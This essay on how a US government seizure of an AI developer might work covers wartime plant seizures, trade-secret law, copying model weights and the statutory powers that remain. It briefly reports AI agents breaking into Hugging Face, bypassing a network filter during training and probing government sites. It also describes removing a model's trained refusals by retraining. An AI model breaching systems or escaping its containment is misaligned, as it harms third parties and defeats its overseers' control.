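Research continued under government ownership, but its quality is hard to judge. The Science History Institute's *The Making of an American Company*, a brochure covering the years to 1946, has a section on research and describes the manufacture of Ansco Color film, but the company produced the brochure as advertising. Chemists at the company's laboratory in Easton, Pennsylvania, kept publishing in scientific journals. In the 1950s the company also began large-scale production of chemicals from acetylene, using methods that came from I.G. Farben. When Switzerland took the ownership dispute to the International Court of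 Justice in 1957, *Time* put the company's assets at $163 million and its yearly sales at $133 million. The company had evidently survived as a business, but these figures do not show whether its laboratories kept up with those of Kodak or DuPont, and they come from a period when the whole chemical industry was growing.

The company stayed in government hands because its ownership was disputed. Its Swiss holding company, Interhandel, denied that it had been acting for Germans, and no level of production could settle that question. After a compromise with the Swiss, the Attorney General sold the stock in 1965 for more than $329 million, according to the U.S. Court of Claims in *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (1971). Dyes and film changed slowly enough that the company could still be sold after 23 years under government control.

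### What would end the takeover of an AI developer

If the government took over an AI developer because its engineers had gone on strike, it could copy the Toledo clause almost word for word. Officials could compare the service's availability, speed and error rate with their levels in the week before the strike, and return the company once they matched. A bankrupt developer would be harder to return, because its owners would still be unable to pay for the chips, even though the service might be working perfectly under the government.

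Suppose instead that the aim was to make the developer secure. Officials could require it to account for every access credential, encrypt the weights, and withstand a month of attempted break-ins by outside testers. Meeting these requirements would be useful evidence of security, but the break-in test would show only that those testers had failed, and a foreign intelligence service might be more skilled.

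There is even less agreement about what to measure to decide whether a model is safe. A model can behave well in tests and badly in use, and the developer's next model would have to be assessed again. The Toledo clause worked because the plants had been running satisfactorily before the strike. A government that seized an AI developer for being dangerous would be objecting to how it normally operated, so it could not make a return to normal the condition for ending the seizure.

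The agency in charge might also be less eager to leave than the War Department was. The Army gained nothing by running tanneries, but people would blame officials who returned an AI developer if it caused a serious accident a month later. Officials would face much less criticism for waiting another month, and then another. If the owners complained, officials could always answer that they were not yet sure the company was safe to return.

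Congress could deal with this by limiting how long a takeover can last. When it extended the president's wartime powers over communications in January 1942, it required the government to stop using the property within six months after the war or threat of war ended, or earlier if Congress set a date by resolution. A law on AI takeovers could similarly fix an end date or let Congress vote to end one. Such a limit would matter more in peacetime, because many seizures that might otherwise have dragged on ended with the war, and the danger from AI would have no clear end date.

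### How quickly a seized developer would fall behind

A bearing made in November 1944 was as useful as one made in August, but leading AI models are soon overtaken. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. It reported in 2026 that the median stay at the top of that index between February 2024 and June 2026 was about seven weeks, slightly shorter than a 60-day seizure.

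Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of the distance lost. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 12 points a year. Progress has been faster recently. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the growth of the best score at about 15 points a year, and a later Epoch AI analysis (September 2026) puts it at 14.

At that rate, a leading developer that made no progress for 60 days would fall 2.3 to 2.5 points behind, or about 6 percent of the distance from GPT-4 to Astra. After 71 days, the median length of a wartime seizure, it would be just under 3 points behind. After three years, the length of the Woods seizure, it would be 42 to 45 points behind, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and Astra, and few customers would want its model.

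This estimate assumes that the developer makes no progress while everyone else keeps their pace, and either assumption could be wrong. Under nominal control, the researchers might keep training models, and the loss could be small. If officials stopped the work, the developer would need time to restart it and would have to manage without anyone who had left. The best score might also rise more slowly without one of the companies that had been raising it. If the government held all the leading American developers at once, they would not fall behind one another, but foreign developers could still catch up.

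### The pauses of August and September 2026

The developers' recent pauses give some idea of what a stop of several weeks does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the two-week pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

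Each company still took its turn with the leading model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. But this is weak evidence that the pauses did little to set the companies back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI was already warning about Astra's hacking abilities on 7 August, which means much of the training must have been complete by then. Any setback from the pause would show up in later models.

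OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer.

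OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. As with the Toledo clause, whoever is in control decides when the condition has been met. But the Secretary of War had production figures that the owners could dispute. OpenAI named no comparable measure, and it is hard to see what a government in its place would have used.

OpenAI also had advantages during its pauses that a seized company would lack. It chose what to stop, and its engineers could tell a risky training run from a harmless one. Officials who could not tell them apart would probably stop both. OpenAI's staff and investors knew that its managers wanted to start again as soon as possible. During a seizure, the staff would have to guess when the government would leave and whether their projects would survive, and competitors would have good reason to recruit them in the meantime.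 Even a prompt return would be less complete than it was in Cleveland, because the owners could not be certain that the government had kept no copy of the weights.

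## Model weights and research knowledge: what could be taken from an AI developer

When the Army left Cleveland Graphite Bronze, the company got its whole plant back, and the Army had no copy of it. Officials who left an AI developer could take a complete working copy of its model with them. They could not copy its data centers, and they would get much of its researchers' knowledge only if the researchers chose to share it. The table covers a case in which officials have legal possession of the developer and working access to its systems.

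| Asset | Can officials take it? | Can they copy it? | Could others operate it? | Could others improve it? | Can the owners get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Yes, within hours | Yes, with chips and the right software | Yes, with skilled researchers | The file, but not its secrecy |
| Training code and data | Yes, though some data licenses may not transfer | Yes | With difficulty, unless the programmers help | Yes, but slowly at first | The files, but not their secrecy |
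| Compute | Yes, or the rental contract | No | Yes | Yes, by adding chips | Yes, apart from wear and lost time |
| Tacit knowledge | No | Only by working with the people who have it | Only if they teach it | Only after learning it | It never left, unless the staff did |
| User data and revenue | Yes, while customers stay | Past records only | Yes | Yes, by attracting users | Records, but not lost customers |

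A government with a copy of an existing model could run it without the company, so comparing an AI developer to a wartime plant understates the government's power to take that model. The same comparison overstates its power to obtain the next model, which depends on people and on experiments they have not yet run.

### Copying a large model

The leading American developers do not publish the size of their models, but companies that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually do. *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the French company Mistral AI's page for one such model, lists 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they come to 2.1 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so copying the weights would take 28 minutes.

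Copying the model's weights would take 4 hours and 40 minutes at one gigabit a second, a speed many offices have, and the copy would fit on a portable disk. Data centers often have much faster connections. At ten gigabits a second, a model ten times as large would take the same time to copy.

Officials would need longer than this in practice. They would have to find the right one among the many versions the developer saved during training, and obtain the keys if the file was encrypted. They would also need the software that runs the model. For an open-weight model that software is public, but a closed developer's software is usually private and may work only with the company's other programs.

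Still, officials who wanted only the current model could probably copy it in less time than the Army spent in Toledo. They could then leave the managers in charge, and the developer could keep serving its customers from the original. This would have been impossible with a shell plant, because the government and the owners could not both use the same machines.

### Running the copy

A copy is useless without chips that have enough fast memory to hold it. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes. A 2.1-terabyte copy would need fifteen of them, or in practice two servers with eight chips each, which would leave little memory for users' requests. Operators can shrink a model by storing each number less precisely, usually with a small loss of quality. Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*, the download page for an earlier model with 675 billion parameters, offers a version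 that fits on a single server of H200s and a smaller one for older chips.

A few servers would therefore be enough for a team of government analysts, but serving the public would take many more. If a million people used the model every day and each received 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the service would have to produce about 116,000 tokens a second. If a pair of servers could produce 10,000 a second, the service would need twelve pairs, or 192 chips, on average, and perhaps three times as many at busy hours. A hundred million users would need about 19,000 chips on average and more than 50,000 at busy hours. These figures depend heavily on the assumed speed, which engineers can raise a great deal by tuning the software. But Mistral trained the earlier model on about 3,000 H200s, according to The Decoder, so the figures suggest that serving a popular model can take more chips than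 training it.

Money would be less of a problem for a small service. At Mistral's list price of $2.10 per million tokens produced, the service for a million people would cost $21,000 a day, not counting the text users send in. The government would also need engineers, like those cloud companies already employ, to distribute requests among the servers, replace failed chips and keep intruders out.

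### How Cursor improved another company's model

Open-weight models are good evidence that outsiders can use a model without its developers' help. *Introducing Mistral 3* (Mistral AI, 2025) states that Mistral released its earlier model under the Apache 2.0 license. Anyone may therefore run the model, change it and sell the result without involving the developers or even telling them.

Outsiders can also improve such a model. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes two phases of further training. Cursor first continued the pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting text, on data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in a close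 imitation of the software its customers use.

The full *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the first phase in more detail. Most of the training used sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage extended this to 256,000 so that the model could take in more code at once, and a final stage covered selected programming tasks. To test whether this phase helped, Cursor's researchers gave a smaller open-weight model from the Qwen family three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by reinforcement learning. The versions with more continued pretraining performed better at the end.

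Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, against 44.2 for Cursor's previous model, 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). A company's own test is weak evidence of how its model compares with competitors' models. The evidence is better for the successor, Composer 2.5, which Cursor also built on Kimi K2.5 and sold to customers. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it ranked third on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

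Cursor had permission to use Kimi, however. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor also had researchers who knew how to train models. One of its employees, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from Kimi and that Cursor had done the rest. If so, a government agency with the same weights but no researchers could not have made Composer, although it could have run Kimi.

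### Refusals that come with the weights

A copied model keeps the behavior its developer trained into it, including refusals of certain requests. Developers also use separate programs to screen requests and answers, which officials could leave out when running their own copy. Trained refusals are harder to remove because the training changed some of the same numbers that the model uses to write and reason, so the file contains no separate list of forbidden subjects to delete.

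Further training can remove a model's refusals to answer certain requests. People who work with open-weight models have often done this by training them on example answers to those requests, which usually takes far less computing than the original training. A government with a few capable researchers could probably do the same to a seized model without the developer's consent.

Officials who wanted to remove one narrow kind of refusal from a model could specify the change and test it. They could write a thousand requests that the model should answer, retrain it and count how many it still refused. They could then repeat older tests of its abilities to see whether any had declined. In jhallard's imagined dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the company is too pessimistic about such a change. It argues that officials cannot specify the model they want because nobody fully understands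 how a model's intelligence is related to its alignment, meaning the training that makes it behave as its developer intends.

The argument is stronger for side effects. A model retrained to help with surveillance might become willing to help with crimes that officials still wanted it to refuse. It might also comply but give poor answers, and officials would notice only if they already knew what a good answer looked like. The developer's staff would know which tests had exposed such problems before. Without the staff, the government could change the model's behavior fairly quickly but would be less sure what else it had changed.

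### Code, data and chips

Training code is easy to copy because even a very large program is tiny compared with the weights. Training data can be much bigger. A petabyte (a thousand terabytes) would take just over nine days to copy at 10 gigabits a second, so officials might prefer to leave the data where it is. Some of it may come from publishers under contracts that allow only the developer to use it.

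Officials with both the code and the data would know more than any outsider can learn from a published training method. Cursor has described how it trained Composer 2 and used the same method for Composer 2.5, but it has not disclosed all the data. A competitor would have to guess at the missing data, while officials at the company could look it up.

Whoever took a developer's files might still struggle to use them. Cursor wrote its training software for a particular Nvidia chip and number format, and it would need changes to run well on other equipment. jhallard points out that a rival developer would know immediately how to use extra chips, but might have trouble using an improvement designed for a different kind of model. Sharing one company's code with another would therefore help less than the number of files suggests, at least until the second company's engineers had adapted it.

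Chips are much more like the property that the government seized in the 1940s. Only one operator can use a chip at a time, and a new operator can run it without knowing the previous one's secrets. jhallard expects that the government could transfer existing data centers to a favored company within weeks, if the company could get them working, while new chips would take months or years to arrive. But taking over a developer's contracts could also mean taking over its bills. Some developers have promised to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing, assuming investors would keep funding them.

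Returning compute is simple by comparison. The owners would get back somewhat older chips, having lost the chance to train models on them in the meantime. Chips have a rental price, so a court could at least begin to estimate what the government owed.

### Users and the money they bring in

A developer's customers help it make its next model. Their questions, corrections and ratings show engineers where its current model fails, and their payments help persuade investors to finance more chips. jhallard describes these as self-reinforcing cycles that can turn a small lead over competitors into a large one.

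Officials could copy the records of past conversations, subject to any privacy promises the developer had made, but future conversations would depend on whether customers stayed. A hospital or a foreign manufacturer might stop sending confidential documents to a service in the government's possession, even if the model and the price were unchanged. Buyers of leather from the Salem tanneries had little reason to worry about this, because they were not sending the tanneries confidential information.

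Montgomery Ward claimed compensation for lost goodwill after the Army left, and an AI developer could have a larger claim of the same kind. The government would return the developer's records at the end of the seizure, but customers who had moved their work to a competitor might not come back. If they didn't, the developer would have less money and less information for training its next model.

Copied weights would also be useful to a government that had no customers for them. jhallard cites reports that xAI staff used Anthropic's Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off. A government that had copied a leading model could speed up the work of its own programmers, or of a company it preferred, by giving them the model to use. The original developer would keep the model but lose the advantage of being the only one to have it.

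### What American companies learned from German patents

The government has taken research knowledge on a large scale before. During the First World War, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let American companies use enemy-owned patents that could help the war effort. In November 1918, Congress amended the act so that the government could confiscate all such patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed many of them to American companies, mostly between 1919 and 1922, for less than the market price.

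Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used this episode to ask whether access to other people's inventions leads companies to invent more themselves. The government had confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents, and 326 American companies licensed 727 of them. The licensed patents fell into 336 narrow technical categories, which Moser and Voena compared with almost 7,000 others in the same branches of chemistry. Using nearly 129,000 American patents granted between 1875 and 1939, they measured how much patenting by American inventors changed in each group after the war. Events that affected all of chemistry, such as tariffs or better university training, should have raised patenting in both groups, so they should not explain a difference between them.

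American inventors later obtained about 20 percent more patents in the licensed categories, relative to the others. The gains were not noticeable until 1927 and reached their full size only eight to nine years after licensing. Through the 1930s, the yearly increase was nearly 60 percent.

American companies chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and Voena looked at French inventors, who could not obtain the licenses, and found no similar increase in the same fields. They also estimated the effect using all the patents that companies could have licensed, whether or not they did, and it was slightly smaller. When each patent is counted only once, in its main category, the increase shrinks to 8 percent and is not statistically significant, although the number of licenses in a category still has a significant effect.

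Several cases suggest why the gains took so long. In a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make the gout drug cincophen from confiscated German patents and failed. The German company BASF had left critical information out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and American companies took almost ten years to reproduce the process. Du Pont needed years of experiments to make indigo dye, even though a British company that had bought a confiscated German plant agreed to share its secrets.

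Du Pont's later record also suggests that companies learned mainly by making things. Its own licenses had roughly four times as much effect on its patenting as licenses held by other companies. Moser and Voena warn that this comparison does not prove causation, because Du Pont may have chosen to license patents that suited research it was already doing.

An AI developer's files would be far more useful than the German patents. A patent is a public document, written by a company that may want to reveal as little as possible, while a developer's code and experiment records are working tools for its own staff. American chemical companies were well behind the Germans in 1919, whereas a rival AI developer would already know most of the field. Both differences should shorten the delay. But even a one-year delay would be serious in AI, because leading models are overtaken so quickly. Patent counts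 are also a poor measure of whether a company has caught up with the leaders in its field.

The owners of the German patents kept inventing. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) found that American licensing of German patents was associated with a 28 percent increase in invention in Germany in the affected fields. This is evidence against the assumption that a developer would give up research after the government shared the developer's secrets. But the German companies still had their laboratories and chemists, while a developer under seizure might lose its staff or its investors.

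### What bomb designers could not write down

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for taking knowledge without the people who have it. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi studied the history of weapons programs and interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore. They argue that designers depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and that if nobody passed it on, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work.

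The growth of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, is part of the study's evidence. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. An early plan for Los Alamos had room for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. In *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, MacKenzie explains that much of the unexpected work was practical. The staff had to learn to mold explosives without cracks, handle plutonium, and set off explosions all around a sphere at almost the same instant.

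The Soviet Union tried to avoid this work by copying. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists then took four years to build one, slightly longer than the Americans had. Yuli Khariton, who led the project, said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

Britain also had an advantage because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Under an agreement with the Americans, the written records stayed there, but members of the group later helped compile from memory a manual for reproducing the bomb. Even so, the British project took five years. None of its members knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium, and they ended up filling gaps between explosive parts with adhesive tape. They also changed the design, partly because they thought it unsafe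 for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb.

MacKenzie admits that these delays are uncertain evidence about tacit knowledge. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, and it is impossible to tell how long the design would have taken if they had already had enough. The time also depended on money, equipment and urgency. The first Soviet and British bombs both worked, so both countries eventually recreated whatever knowledge they lacked.

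The early history of the Livermore laboratory is closer to what would happen if a new team took over an AI developer's records. When it opened in 1952, it did not need to produce its own plutonium or uranium, and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. But few of them had designed a bomb, and bad relations with Los Alamos made it difficult to work together. They decided to try new designs instead of copying existing ones. Their first bomb, tested in March 1953, was so weak that it left its tower standing. Two more tests also failed or fell far short, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955. A new design might have failed at Los Alamos too, but the case shows that a team with complete records of an existing product still needs trial and error to develop a new one.

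By the 1980s, nuclear weapon designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but those whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs could not replace experience. They said a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to put all his knowledge into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't. Some of them were arguing against a nuclear test ban at the time, so they had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. But colleagues who favored a ban did not deny that experience was important.

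Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store and copy by impersonal means, such as computer files. Model weights are explicit by that definition, even though nobody can read them and say what they mean. Soviet scientists who received a description of a bomb still had to build it, whereas officials who copied a model would have the finished product and could make more copies without understanding how it worked. The study therefore has little bearing on using a current model and much more on making the next one.

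AI researchers have some advantages over bomb designers. They can run thousands of small experiments, and their computers record the settings and results automatically. Bomb designers could carry out only a limited number of tests, which destroyed nearby instruments within moments. A new AI team could therefore learn faster than a new bomb team, and it might find the reasons for some of the old team's choices in that team's messages.

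A four-year-old AI model would be of little interest, whereas a bomb built to a four-year-old design still explodes. jhallard describes researchers making important decisions under time pressure with little more than intuition, and sometimes being unable to explain why an experiment worked. A new team could not learn from a record of the settings which ones had mattered. The government might do well enough if it wanted only a competent model. Similarly, Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear weapon reasonably quickly. But keeping up with the best AI developers would be much harder if the experienced researchers had left.

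### Why a copied secret cannot be returned

After the Army left Montgomery Ward, Sewell Avery could cancel the rule on union membership, but the unions still knew the pay figures that the Army had given them. An AI developer would have the same problem with its weights, code and research plans. Officials could delete their copies in front of the owners' engineers, but they could not prove that no other copy existed, and specialists who had read the code would still remember what they had learned.

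In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered how the Constitution protects trade secrets. To sell a pesticide, the chemical company Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data about the product's effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. It sued over a 1978 law that let the EPA use one company's data when considering a competitor's application, and disclose much of the data to the public.

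The Court ruled that a trade secret is property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats it as property. Its value comes from the owner's ability to keep it from others, so owners lose that property once the government discloses the secret or lets others use it, even if the information remains useful to them. By this reasoning, an AI developer could claim compensation although it still had its own copy of the weights. Its case would be clearest if officials gave the model to a rival. If they only stored a copy or used one inside the government, a court might find it harder to measure the developer's loss.

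Monsanto won only in part. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law explicitly promised to keep trade secrets confidential, and the Court said that breaking this promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted earlier, when there was no promise, or later, when the law gave notice of how the agency would use the data. In all three periods, Monsanto submitted the data voluntarily in return for permission to sell its products.

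A seized developer would not have volunteered anything, so its claim would probably be stronger. It might have less protection for information it had already given to government testers without a promise of secrecy.

The Court also set aside an order that had stopped the EPA from using the data, because Monsanto could sue the government for money afterward if there was a taking. Competitors would benefit most directly, but Congress still had a public purpose in avoiding duplicate research and getting products to consumers sooner. If Congress authorized officials to copy a developer's weights, the developer might therefore be able to demand payment but not prevent the copying.

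The amount of compensation would be very hard to settle. In the Pewee coal case, the courts could add up the extra wages and benefits the government had ordered. A model's owners might ask for the cost of training it, or for all the sales they expected to lose. The government could reply that competitors would have overtaken the model within months. That reply would be weaker for the training methods, which the developer might have used in several later models.

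Officials could reduce the problem by never copying the model. They could run it only on the developer's own servers, record every large data transfer, and let the owners' security staff inspect the records. These limits would hardly hinder them if they had taken the company to keep a service running. But if they had taken it to obtain the model, they would have to choose between keeping a copy and being able to return the company as they had found it.

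## From the steel mills in 1952 to Anthropic in 2026: what legal power remains

Officials who wanted to copy an AI developer's weights or run its data centers would need legal authority, but the statutes behind most of the wartime seizures have expired. Several narrower powers remain, and in February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use one against Anthropic.

### What wartime judges decided

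In April 1944 the Army seized the Ken-Rad Tube and Lamp Corporation, which employed about 5,000 people making radio tubes and lamps in Kentucky and Indiana. The company had refused to apply a War Labor Board wage order, which it considered invalid because, among other reasons, the board had not given it a hearing. In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (Swinford, 1944), a federal judge decided that the seizure's legality did not depend on whether the board's order was valid. The company had to prove that the president had acted arbitrarily, and it had not. The judge upheld the seizure under the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 and added that, in wartime, the Constitution alone would have justified it.

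By then Ken-Rad seemed willing to let the Army stay if it did not raise wages. Judge Swinford replied that if the president could take the plants, he could also decide how to run them. An AI developer facing a judge with the same view could block an order to retrain its model only by defeating the whole seizure.

In the second Montgomery Ward case, Judge Sullivan ruled against the government in January 1945. The 1943 act covered plants, mines and facilities equipped for manufacturing, production or mining. After consulting several dictionaries, Sullivan concluded that "production" did not include distribution, so the act did not cover a retailer. He also rejected the government's argument that the president could take the stores under his constitutional powers. An appeals court read "production" more broadly and reversed him in June, but the Army returned the stores in October, before the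 Supreme Court could hear the case. Because there was no longer a live dispute, the Court vacated the appeals court's judgment as moot, which removed its force as a precedent.

The first Ward seizure also ended without a ruling, because the Commerce Department returned the property while the judge was still considering the case. A short takeover of an AI developer could end the same way, and officials might have copied the model by then.

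The seizure power in the 1943 act ended when the president proclaimed the end of hostilities, and he could operate what he had already seized for only six more months. Truman issued the proclamation on 31 December 1946, so the government had to return the coal mines by the end of June 1947.

### Why Truman lost the steel case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a national strike by the steelworkers' union was due to begin. He did not rely on any particular statute. The draft law of 1948 and the Defense Production Act of 1950 both let him take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. It called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

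The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June by six votes to three, less than eight weeks after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from either Congress or the Constitution. Congress had not given it, and in 1947 had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labor emergencies. Black also denied that the president's military power as commander in chief let him take private property at home to keep production going. He thought it didn't matter that earlier presidents had seized businesses without Congress's permission. The government returned the mills, and the steelworkers began a strike that lasted more than seven weeks.

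The Court stopped the seizure immediately instead of leaving the companies to sue for money later, partly because the damage from the government running a working business would be hard to measure. Monsanto received a weaker remedy in its dispute over pesticide data, where Congress had authorized the government's actions. An AI developer would therefore have a much better chance of stopping a takeover, rather than only being compensated for it, if the president acted without a statute.

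Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and later courts have relied heavily on his separate opinion. He divided presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has to rely on his own constitutional authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
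- If the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him control of the matter and denies it to Congress.

Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had set procedures for taking property and Truman had not followed them. A president who seized an AI developer without using one of the surviving statutes would face much the same objection. Government lawyers could reply that Congress voted against labor seizures in 1947 but has never voted on seizing AI developers, so its wishes are unclear. Ken-Rad would give them little help, because Swinford was writing during a declared world war, and eight years later the Supreme Court rejected a similar constitutional argument during the fighting in Korea.

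### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, the act's main remaining power over unwilling companies is in Title I, which lets the president require them to fill defense orders ahead of their other work. An AI developer might have to process the government's requests before those of other customers. Agencies regularly use this power, including for software.

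The president can also require a company to accept an order, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But courts have hardly tested these broader powers. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

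Title I of the Defense Production Act lets officials give a company orders, which its managers must carry out or risk a fine and up to a year in prison. Officials cannot occupy the company or dismiss its managers. The priority power also excludes employment contracts, so an order to Anthropic would not oblige its researchers to stay. The government would depend on the existing managers at least as much as it did in the coal mines, but this time it could not replace them.

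Most of the act also has an expiry date, which Congress keeps postponing. In December 2025 Congress moved it from January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law that President Trump signed at the beginning of September extended the defense production authorities again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. The Senate draft of that law, the Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set the new date at 11 December 2026. Without a further extension, the priority and allocation powers would lapse on that date.

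Congress is considering a longer renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the act to September 2031 and let the president use its priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The new condition might not protect an AI developer much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and have declared dozens in the past fifty years.

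### Laws that still allow possession

At least three older laws let the president go further and take control of private property. Congress appears never to have repealed them.

- Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the draft law that the Supreme Court mentioned in the steel case, lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, or for the nuclear weapons program. If a company refuses the order or fails to fill it properly, the government can take possession of its plant, mine or other facility and operate it. The country does not have to be at war.

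- The industrial mobilization section of Title 10, the part of the federal code that covers the armed forces, applies in time of war or when war is imminent. The government can order products that a manufacturer usually makes or is capable of making. If the owner refuses to make them, to give the order precedence or to charge a reasonable price, the government can seize the plant and pay rent for it.

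- The communications law of January 1942 allows the president, during a war or threat of war, to close facilities for wire communication or have the government use them. The owners are entitled to compensation.

Section 18 and the Title 10 clause resemble the 1940 draft law more than the 1943 act, because they cover owners who refuse government orders. The government could use them against an AI developer only after placing an order that the company refused or failed to fill, so a strike alone would not be enough.

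### Whether a model is an article and a data center is a plant

A data center fits fairly easily under "other facility" in section 18, since it is a building full of machines. Model weights are a harder fit. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court decided that "articles" in a trade law meant material things, not digital files sent over the internet. That ruling does not control the meaning of "articles" in a defense law, but a developer would certainly cite it. The government could answer that Congress in 1948 wanted the armed forces to get whatever they needed and could not have been expected to mention software.

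Judge Sullivan's distinction between production and distribution would cause more trouble. Training a model is easy to call production, because one of the dictionaries he used defined "produce" as bringing something into existence. Selling access to a finished model looks more like distribution, as in Ward's stores. However, the model writes a new answer to each request, so the government could argue that the developer's data centers are producing text. The appeals court in Ward's case might have accepted that argument, but its ruling is no longer a precedent.

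Each statute poses further obstacles. Section 18 covers products for the exclusive use of the armed forces or the nuclear program, so a version of a model made for the military would qualify more easily than the public version. It also lets the government seize the facilities of the company that refused the order, but many AI developers rent their data centers. Title 10 requires a war to be under way or imminent, and a court might have to decide whether an undeclared conflict such as the 2026 war with Iran was enough.

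The communications law could help a government shut down a service, since it explicitly allows closing a facility. But Congress wrote it for telephone and telegraph networks, and a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to a company that only sends its model's answers over somebody else's network.

The government's case is therefore much stronger for chips and buildings than for weights. If officials lawfully took a data center, they would probably find the weights on its disks, and Swinford's opinion would support their claim to decide how the weights are used. But a more skeptical judge could ask whether Congress, when it allowed the government to operate a facility, also allowed it to take away a copy of the owner's most valuable secret.

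The Defense Production Act covers a wider range of activities than the statutes that allow possession, which are mainly about physical goods. It applies to services as well as materials, and its definition of services includes developing critical technology. It is therefore the statute that most clearly covers an AI developer's work, but it does not allow the government to take possession.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

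The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company had agreed by early 2026 to drop all its restrictions on military use except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

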